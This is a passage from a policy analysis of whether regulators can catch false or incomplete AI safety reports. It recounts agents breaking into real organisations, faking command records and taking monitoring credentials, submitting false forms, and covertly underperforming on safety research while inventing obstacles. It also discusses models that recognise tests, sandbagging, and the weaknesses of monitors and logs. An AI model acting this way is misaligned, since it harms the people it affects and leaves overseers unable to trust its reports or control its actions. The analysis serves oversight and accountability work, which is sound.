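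In one of these incidents, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The registry's automatic security checks removed it, apparently without anyone there learning where it came from. In another, Claude accessed a company database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting to look and notified the victims three days later. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

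The July account omitted a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's staff discovered it in August, when they were gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR and found a set that their earlier search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed the break-in on 9 September and described a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

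Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it reported two recurring alignment problems: Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. The facts of the three original break-ins had not changed, so a regulator with only the July report would have had an accurate account of them but a rather reassuring interpretation.

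Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorted the behaviour into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, but some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

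On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, suggesting that it might have information. It had been inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. The police told the Associated Press that they knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days later (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026). The tip had never reached investigators, and the police then found it in the site's records, labelled as spam.

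*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official as saying that an Anthropic model had also submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. According to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so most of the delay in Philadelphia came before the company knew. A tighter reporting deadline would have saved a week or two at most. Finding the form submission in July would have required better monitoring, and the receiving agencies were poorly placed to help because it looked like ordinary spam to them.

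### A complaint built from published documents

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, based its February complaint on documents OpenAI had already made public, not on a leak or a victim's account. It compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with the company's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released the week before. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them, which would break SB 53.

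OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

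OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results on benchmarks of autonomous work. An outsider can argue about what the framework means, but would need access to the model and the test results to determine whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public outcome has followed.

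This case gives some support to SB 53's reliance on published frameworks, because a small group spotted a possible breach within days. The same method can't work on the confidential summaries sent to Cal OES.

### Who found each problem first

| Finder | Problem | What the developer said or left out | Time to discovery or disclosure | Response by agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Hugging Face break-in, 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's first statement omitted the May sightings | Public on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | Subpoenas, EU requests, California lawsuit |
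| Company | Three break-ins by Claude, the earliest in April | Anthropic said nothing until its July search | Three to four months for the earliest | FTC and EU inquiries |
| Company, preparing records for an evaluator | Fourth break-in by Claude, January | Missing from Anthropic's July account | Seven to eight months | FTC and EU inquiries |
| Company | False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic said nothing until October | 81 days until police knew | White House demanded immediate reporting |
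| Journalist | How long OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki | OpenAI has not said | Weeks, according to Reuters' sources | None announced |
| Outside group | Agents on the German wiki, from May | OpenAI stayed silent until the press report | About four months | Commission confirmed receiving a report |
| Outside group | Safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI says its framework did not require them | Days after release | None announced |
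| Evaluator | Faked command records in the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's first sets of transcripts did not reveal them | About six weeks until public | None announced |
| Agency, in its own test | Unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 | Nothing; the agency ran the test | Public on 4 August; test dates unclear | Agency changed its testing |
| Agency, by subpoena | OpenAI's other losses of control | OpenAI had disclosed 27 of at least 80 | Public in November | California lawsuit |

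The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran its own test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in which it deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute itself disclosed the problem publicly, and it no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

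This is decent evidence that officials who run a model can find things without waiting for its developer. Anthropic had made no report, however, so this is not an example of inspectors catching a bad one. The institute had also helped cause the incident it discovered.

California's subpoena exposed a gap between what OpenAI knew and what it had told the public. But Bonta's office knew whom to ask because Hugging Face had raised the alarm, and the figure came from OpenAI itself. No agency is publicly known to have discovered a developer's missing or false report without a lead from someone else.

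### Employees who know something is wrong

The people who told Reuters that OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki knew what the company knew, which is usually hardest for an outsider to establish. SB 53 protects some employees who report such things. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that a frontier developer may not adopt rules that stop a covered employee from disclosing what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a danger to public health or safety or a breach of the Act, and may not retaliate against an employee who does so.

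The Act defines these terms narrowly. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out much of a company's staff. An early draft also protected contractors and unpaid advisers. The danger must be specific and substantial, and must result from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

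SB 53 probably would not have protected Reuters' sources, because journalists are not on that list. It might not have protected them even if they had gone to the attorney general, since a wiki full of test answers is far from a catastrophe. An older California law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of the law. That helps people outside the safety teams, but only if there is a breach to report, and probably no law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki.

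In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report such breaches. It covers more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, former staff and job applicants, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public, for example after the authorities fail to act. It is unclear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco.

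None of the cases in the table is known to have started with a report through either channel. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of employees' reports, which will provide the first official figures for the state. A low number could mean that little is wrong, that few employees qualify or that people are afraid to report.

### The cases nobody knows about

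The year's record contains a good argument for trusting developers. The victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins, so the company could probably have kept quiet. It told them anyway, and later disclosed a fourth incident and gave a less flattering explanation of the first three, all without a subpoena. This counts against the view that companies disclose only when they are forced to.

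Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had gone public, and OpenAI went public after Hugging Face did. Much of the year's openness therefore traces back to one victim, Hugging Face, which had good security logs. If the agents had attacked a less watchful company, much less might have become public.

A more basic problem is that the known cases are a biased sample. If a developer conceals an incident successfully, it never appears in a table. Suppose developers voluntarily disclose a share v of their incidents, and outsiders discover a share d of the rest. Voluntary disclosures then make up this share of the known cases:

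v / (v + (1 − v) × d)

If developers disclose 20% of incidents and outsiders find 5% of the others, the public learns of 24% of all incidents, and about 83% of those (0.20 / 0.24) were disclosed by developers. The public could easily conclude that developers are frank, even though they had concealed or missed four incidents out of five.

Those percentages are invented, but OpenAI's answer to California gives a rough idea of a real one. The company had publicly disclosed about a third of the losses of control it admitted to, though some of the rest may have been trivial. This is the only case in which an official compelled a developer to give a total.

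The sample is also skewed towards incidents that leave traces outsiders can see. In a post about alignment problems that OpenAI had disclosed, Mowshowitz observed that the models had mostly escaped their test environments to announce that they had finished a task. That made the escapes easy to spot, but a model that got out for some other reason might not have revealed its escape. A dangerous result that a company omits from its safety report would leave no trace on the internet.

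Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is the best evidence against a large number of hidden incidents, at least for one company and one kind of incident. The wider search found the four known break-ins again, which is encouraging. But the company searched its own records using its own model, and within weeks it had found the form submissions and other less serious cases.

### What a random sample could settle

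An independent auditor could estimate what share of reportable incidents a developer left unreported by drawing a random sample of its internal records and checking how many of the incidents in it the developer had reported. The choice of records matters a great deal because incidents can be rare. In its first search, Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing even one break-in, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

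It would be far cheaper to sample the alerts and incident tickets that a company's staff had already opened and closed. Reports are most likely to have gone missing there, as with the alert that OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed in June. If an auditor checked 300 randomly chosen alerts and found no unreported incident, the auditor could be roughly 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the alerts involved one. A company with 10,000 alerts a year could still have almost 100 unreported incidents, so a regulator might want a bigger sample of the alerts that staff had rated serious.

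An auditor who sampled only alerts would miss anything that never triggered one, including the Philadelphia tip if no monitor flagged it. To catch such cases, the auditor would need a separate sample of raw logs, concentrated on runs where the model had internet access or weakened safeguards. The auditor, not the company, has to draw the sample from a complete list, to avoid a repeat of the incomplete transcripts that OpenAI first picked for the Hugging Face investigators.

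## Whether agencies could notice a false technical claim

An agency that obtains a developer's records still needs people who can tell whether the records support what the company said. Governments employ few such people, and even a skilled official may find that a calculation depends on one number that only the developer has measured.

### Staff at the AI Office

The EU's AI Office probably has more specialist staff than any other body that can compel frontier developers to answer. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In July a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people, including 38 on the safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts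 Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36.

By any of these counts, fewer than 50 people have to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control for every developer in the Act's top category. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should therefore concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a September New York Times article which found that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needed for enforcement.

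Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. The whole office has about 145 people, but many of them do other work. The safety and compliance teams together have 72. The Commission has proposed 38 more people for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 joined those two teams, they would have 110 people.

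Hiring has been difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two of the office's staff left for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025.

The office can also call on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission, they serve renewable 24-month terms, and their fields include cybersecurity, model evaluation and the measurement of compute. Most have university jobs, so the panel adds less capacity than 60 employees would. If each member gave two days a month, which is a guess, the office would gain the equivalent of six or seven full-time people. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who sits on the panel, is also the office's lead scientific adviser and supports its work on model testing.

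Some panel members know OpenAI's systems unusually well. Hjalmar Wijk was one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's premises, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has a team working inside OpenAI. They would be hard to fool, but the Commission would have to decide whether they were independent enough to evaluate OpenAI.

Some evidence suggests that the office uses its people well. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote after the first requests for information that the office had "done its homework". However, drafting a good question takes less technical skill than checking the answer.

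### Staff in California, New York and Washington

California's governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 for Cal OES to help local governments plan for rescuing pets in evacuations. The SB 53 money was for setting up channels for developers and the public to submit reports, and the proposal did not mention checking those reports.

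Cal OES has some related expertise. The SB 53 reporting portal is on the page of its cybersecurity unit, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to a California Legislature analysis, the agency also asked for two temporary staff with technical AI expertise for a separate law on sharing information about AI and cyber threats. Michael Chen, a co-author of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a detailed guide to implementing SB 53, has joined the agency. Of the guide's 17 other writers and advisers, one has since gone to Anthropic and another to OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for staff.

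The governor proposed eight SB 53 posts and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice, but did not specify how many posts were for lawyers and how many for engineers. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who runs the department, described a wider "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" in Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) and said his office was "beefing up" its expertise. The office can also hire specialists for a particular case. For example, it planned to pay software consultants and expert witnesses for lawsuits over illegal online gambling. But an office usually hires an expert witness after it suspects something, so this helps more with proving a false claim than with noticing one.

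California may soon rely on outside organisations for much of the work of checking developers' technical claims. Governor Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. He has ordered agencies to put both into effect quickly. The state would still need some engineers of its own to judge whether auditors did the job properly.

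New York's office opens in January 2027 inside a department that has many staff who can examine a bank's accounts but no record of testing frontier models. The FTC has had an Office of Technology since 2023, whose technologists advise its lawyers on cases. Their work ranges from children's apps to online advertising, and the commission's two AI investigations could produce more logs than they could read.

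### The UK and US testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have more experience testing frontier models than any other government bodies, but neither can make a developer hand over a model or a document.

The UK institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Centre for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it could work like "great startups within government" because it was free from much of the usual bureaucracy. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had tested over 30 advanced models and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards.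 Finding one took the institute's experts about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

So the institute can tell a strong safeguard from a weak one if the company lets it test them. A developer can decline to submit a model, allow only a few days for testing or withhold the records of its own tests. The US center works under similar voluntary agreements. It does not need permission to test models whose weights anyone can download, and in 2025 it evaluated several from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The weights of the most capable American models are not available for download.

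Europe could combine its powers with British or American skills. Christoph mentions that the EU, the US and the UK belong to an international network that is developing shared methods for evaluating models. Sharing methods is easy, but the Commission would find it much harder to send another government a developer's confidential records, because EU law protects the trade secrets in them.

| Body | Known specialist capacity | Power to compel developers |
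|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 40 people on AI safety, plus a panel of 60 advisers | Documents and model access |
| Cal OES | Two posts proposed for SB 53 | None beyond the reports the law requires |
| California attorney general | Eight posts proposed for SB 53 | Subpoenas |
| New York's new office | Opens in January 2027 | Only what the Act requires developers to file |
| FTC | A technology office that serves all its cases | Documents and sworn testimony |
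| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Specialist testers in a standards agency | None |

### Checking a figure for training compute

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained a model with 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would keep the model below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. An official can check the figure in two ways. One starts from the model and its data:

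operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words that the model processes. For each token, the model does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

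The other estimate starts from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful calculation. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 model in 2024 to try both formulas. The largest version had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same as Meta's own figure. Meta also reported about 31 million chip-hours and utilisation of 38% to 43%. With the chip's peak speed of just under 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the second formula gives between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This estimate is up to a quarter higher, probably because the chip-hours include interruptions and later training. The two results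 are close enough for a rough check, but an error of a quarter could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

Now take a made-up developer that used 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, for 100 days. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so at full speed the chips could have done 1.73 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The legal result depends on utilisation:

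| Utilisation | Operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| 50% | 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| 60% | 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |

The model crosses the threshold at about 58% utilisation. An official who knew the number of chips and the dates, perhaps from a lease or a news report, still could not tell whether the law covered the model. A claim of 40% would sound normal, since Meta reported about that much.

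The peak speed is also open to dispute, because many chips work about twice as fast if they store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. If the developer used the faster format and the official assumed the slower one, the true figure at 40% utilisation would be 1.38 × 10<sup>26</sup>, not 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The formula based on parameters can mislead in a similar way. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct calculation gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An official who counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and wrongly conclude that the model was over the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Reinforcement learning makes the formula even less reliable, because a model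 may generate many attempts at a task and learn from only some of them.

The records that would settle a dispute are fairly ordinary engineering documents:

- the model's configuration file, which gives the number of parameters it uses per token
- logs of the training data as it went in, including any repeated passes
- the scheduling system's record of which chips ran each job, and when
- the chips' own performance counters, which show how busy they were and which number format they used
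- records of the attempts that the model generated during reinforcement learning
- the data centre operator's bills for chips and electricity

If somebody else owns the data centre, the bills are useful because the developer didn't write them. An agency can use them to confirm roughly how many chips ran and for how long, but they are a poor guide to utilisation. The performance counters are a much better one. The AI Office could have trouble getting them from a data centre operator, because its formal requests go only to model providers, and the FTC would rarely have grounds to ask.

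An official who suspected that the logs were fake could ask the developer to repeat parts of the training run. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, with a saved copy of the model at the start and end of each, and the developer has falsified 10% of them. Repeating 30 segments at random would hit at least one false segment about 96% of the time. The results would not match exactly, because of small differences in how chips round numbers, so the official would have to allow some tolerance. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, repeating 30 segments would keep 1,000 chips busy for nearly three months. The Commission could afford that, but Cal OES would need far more than two people to do it.

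### Rerunning a safety test

The obvious way to check a claim about safeguards is to repeat the company's test. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. An official sends 200 similar requests and the model complies with five. If the 99% figure is true, the official should expect about two failures, but five or more will still happen about 5% of the time by chance, so the official ought to run a larger test before accusing the company. If that test produced 25 failures in 1,000 requests, chance would no longer be a believable explanation. The company could still argue that the official's requests were harder than its own, so the official also needs the company's exact questions, settings and scoring rules.

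How much a rerun can confirm depends on the access behind it:

| Access | What a rerun can confirm | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether the version customers use today refuses the requests | Which model answered, and whether the model or a separate filter refused |
| A connection with filters off and the model's reasoning visible | What the model does without outside safeguards | Whether this is the model the company tested, and whether it is hiding an ability |
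| The weights, on the developer's machines | The model's identity, and often abilities that more training can bring out | Whether the company ran other tests and left them out |
| An employee's access, including test records | Whether the company reported every recorded test, and who saw the results | Tests that nobody recorded |

A model's identity can be hard to establish. Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined ways to detect whether a company has swapped one model for another behind the same connection. Methods that relied only on the model's text were unreliable at detecting subtle swaps, such as a switch to a compressed version of the same model. An official with access to the weights can instead use a hash, a short digital fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. If the developer recorded the hash on the day of the original test,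 even a tiny change to the weights since then would produce a different hash.

Testing is much better at disproving a safety claim than at proving one. If the UK institute finds one universal jailbreak, it has disproved the claim that none exists. But seven hours of searching without finding one doesn't prove the claim, because a better team might find one in eight.

### Models that behave differently when tested

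A rerun also relies on the model behaving in a test as it does elsewhere, and research over the past two years has made that much less safe to assume. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

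Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the models' written reasoning, they found that awareness of a test reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the test.

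A simple calculation shows how badly this could mislead a regulator. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10% of real cases but only 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 95% of tests. The official will see violations in about

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%

of tests, one-seventeenth of the true rate. The developer's own tests would give the same result, so the official's rerun would appear to confirm the company's report. These percentages are invented, and they are probably harsher than the truth for most current models.

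Officials with deeper access can check whether a model behaves differently when it is less able to recognise a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes how researchers weakened the internal signals associated with recognising a test and then ran the tests again. In some cases the model misbehaved more often. This method requires changing the model's internal state as it runs, which an outsider could not do through an ordinary connection. The EU's rules let officials ask for that kind of access.

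Tests of what a model can do face a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the UK institute and its partners, one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Watching the models' answers failed because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one. Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task worked better. It restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

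That result is more encouraging for a regulator than it may sound, because an official can find out how dangerous a model is without proving that it was sandbagging. It is enough to train the model briefly on the task and measure what it can do afterwards.

A model can also be more dangerous when it wrongly believes it is being tested. Claude broke into real organisations during Anthropic's exercises partly because it dismissed evidence that it was no longer in a simulation. A test that measures only how a model acts when it thinks the situation is real would not detect that failure.

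### Checking logs after an incident

For claims about incidents, the evidence is mostly in logs, and no agency could read all of them. An official can instead read a random sample. If a share p of the entries show a problem, the chance that n random entries include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of the entries in a log show a problem, a random sample of 100 entries will include at least one of them 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 will 95% of the time. The size of the log hardly matters, so a sample of 300 works about as well for ten million entries as for a hundred thousand.

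This calculation holds only if the reader recognises every problem on sight. If a tired official, or an AI model helping with the reading, recognises only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in 300 entries falls to about 78%, and getting back to 95% takes about 600 entries. Agent logs are hard to read, partly because the meaning of a harmless-looking command may depend on something the agent did hours earlier.

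It also assumes that the log is complete. If somebody has deleted nine out of ten of the incriminating entries, the same sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of including one of those that remain, and if they have deleted all of them, no sample will find any.

Well-tested methods can make a log hard to alter. The system can give each entry a hash that covers both the entry and the previous hash, linking the entries in a chain. Someone at a developer who deleted a June alert in August would have to recalculate every later hash to hide the deletion. To make this detectable, the company has to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. An official who received one on 30 June could compare it with the hash for the same date in the August log and see that someone had changed the records. Web browsers have used a version of this method for years to catch false website certificates.

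A hash reveals practically nothing about the log entries it was computed from, so a company could send one every day without exposing a trade secret. The agency would need almost no technical staff to receive and store the hashes, and even Cal OES could do it with two people. If the state later subpoenaed the logs, the attorney general could check them against the hashes. No current law requires companies to send hashes, and they would have reason to dislike such a requirement because the hashes would also preserve evidence for private lawsuits.

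Hashes prove only that nobody changed an entry after the system recorded it, and an entry could have been false from the start. The agents in the Hugging Face attack faked some of their own command records and obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. The most useful logs therefore come from equipment that the agents cannot control, such as the network gateway that carries all their traffic. The computers running the agents should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them.

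An official can test whether a log is missing entries by secretly arranging harmless violations, such as a test agent contacting a forbidden website, and then looking for them in the log. If only 14 of 20 appear, the log has lost about 30% of such events. With so few tests, the real loss could easily be 15% or 50%, but even 15% would make a reassuring sample worthless. The official can also check the log against records from outside the company, such as a cloud provider's traffic data or the visitor log of a website like the German wiki, which can show activity that the developer's log should contain.

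### What developers fail to notice themselves

All these checks can confirm a report that is honest, complete by the company's standards and still wrong. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes an example. Staff had noticed the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. To investigate, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

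OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. If a regulator had asked in the summer whether the monitors had caught the model sabotaging safety work, OpenAI could truthfully have answered that they had found very little. An inspector who sampled the monitors' alerts would have agreed. The missed behaviour became visible only when somebody compared the same work under two descriptions.

A regulator could demand that kind of comparison, but it needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%, an evaluator would need roughly 490 graded items under each description, assuming the results were independent. With only 50 under each, the evaluator would usually miss the difference.

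OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, but did not find the exact cause. It also argued that the model would have been right to openly refuse many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitors. That makes the model's motives look less sinister, but the concealment matters more to someone checking a report, because poor work looks like an honest failure, while a refusal would appear in the log.

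Regulators should ask how often a developer's monitors catch known problems, as well as what they caught. Suppose a company plants 100 examples of bad behaviour in its logs and its monitors flag 20. If the monitors also flagged five real cases that month, the true number could be about 25. With monitors this weak, a report of zero cases would be little evidence that there were none. The estimate depends on how closely the planted examples resemble real misbehaviour, and staff can't plant a kind they haven't thought of.

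Companies may also find problems that no regulator would think to look for. The safety research gap was discovered because people who worked with the model every day thought its excuses were odd. The AI Office has tried to collect some of this informal knowledge through its whistleblower channel and a separate channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models. The European Commission promises to treat these businesses' reports confidentially. Such a business might notice before any official that a model's safeguards had changed, but it would know nothing about a model that the developer used only internally.

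### Which false claims an agency would probably catch

An agency with the right documents would probably notice a compute figure that was wrong by a factor of three or more. The AI Office could do the calculation now, and its panel includes specialists in measuring compute. The Office would probably miss a false claim of 40% utilisation when the truth was 60%, unless it obtained data from the chips' performance counters. Cal OES lacks the records and, judging by its proposed budget, the staff. There would be good reason to expect agencies to catch more false claims if chips routinely produced signed measurements, or if an agency published a case in which it had used a data centre's records to correct a developer's figure.

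Officials are most likely to catch a false claim that a released model's safeguards are strong, because a single good attack can disprove it. The UK institute has shown that government staff can find such attacks repeatedly. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand the access it would need, and a completed evaluation that contradicted a developer's results would show that it also has the skill. Claims that a model is well behaved, or lacks a dangerous ability, deserve less confidence even after officials have rerun every test. Officials could be considerably more confident in these claims if models could not tell the tests from real work, or if there were evidence that further training reliably exposes hidden abilities in the largest models, not only in those researchers have built for experiments.

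An agency would be least likely to notice a missing or misleading report about an incident inside a developer. No law gives officials a steady supply of complete, protected logs, and the developer's monitors may also have missed the incident. The Commission's October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are a useful test. If officials learn from the answers about an escape that no company, victim or journalist had already made public, a written demand backed by a large fine may be more effective than it now appears. The case for inspecting the logs directly will be much stronger if a whistleblower or a hacked website later reveals an escape that the answers left out.
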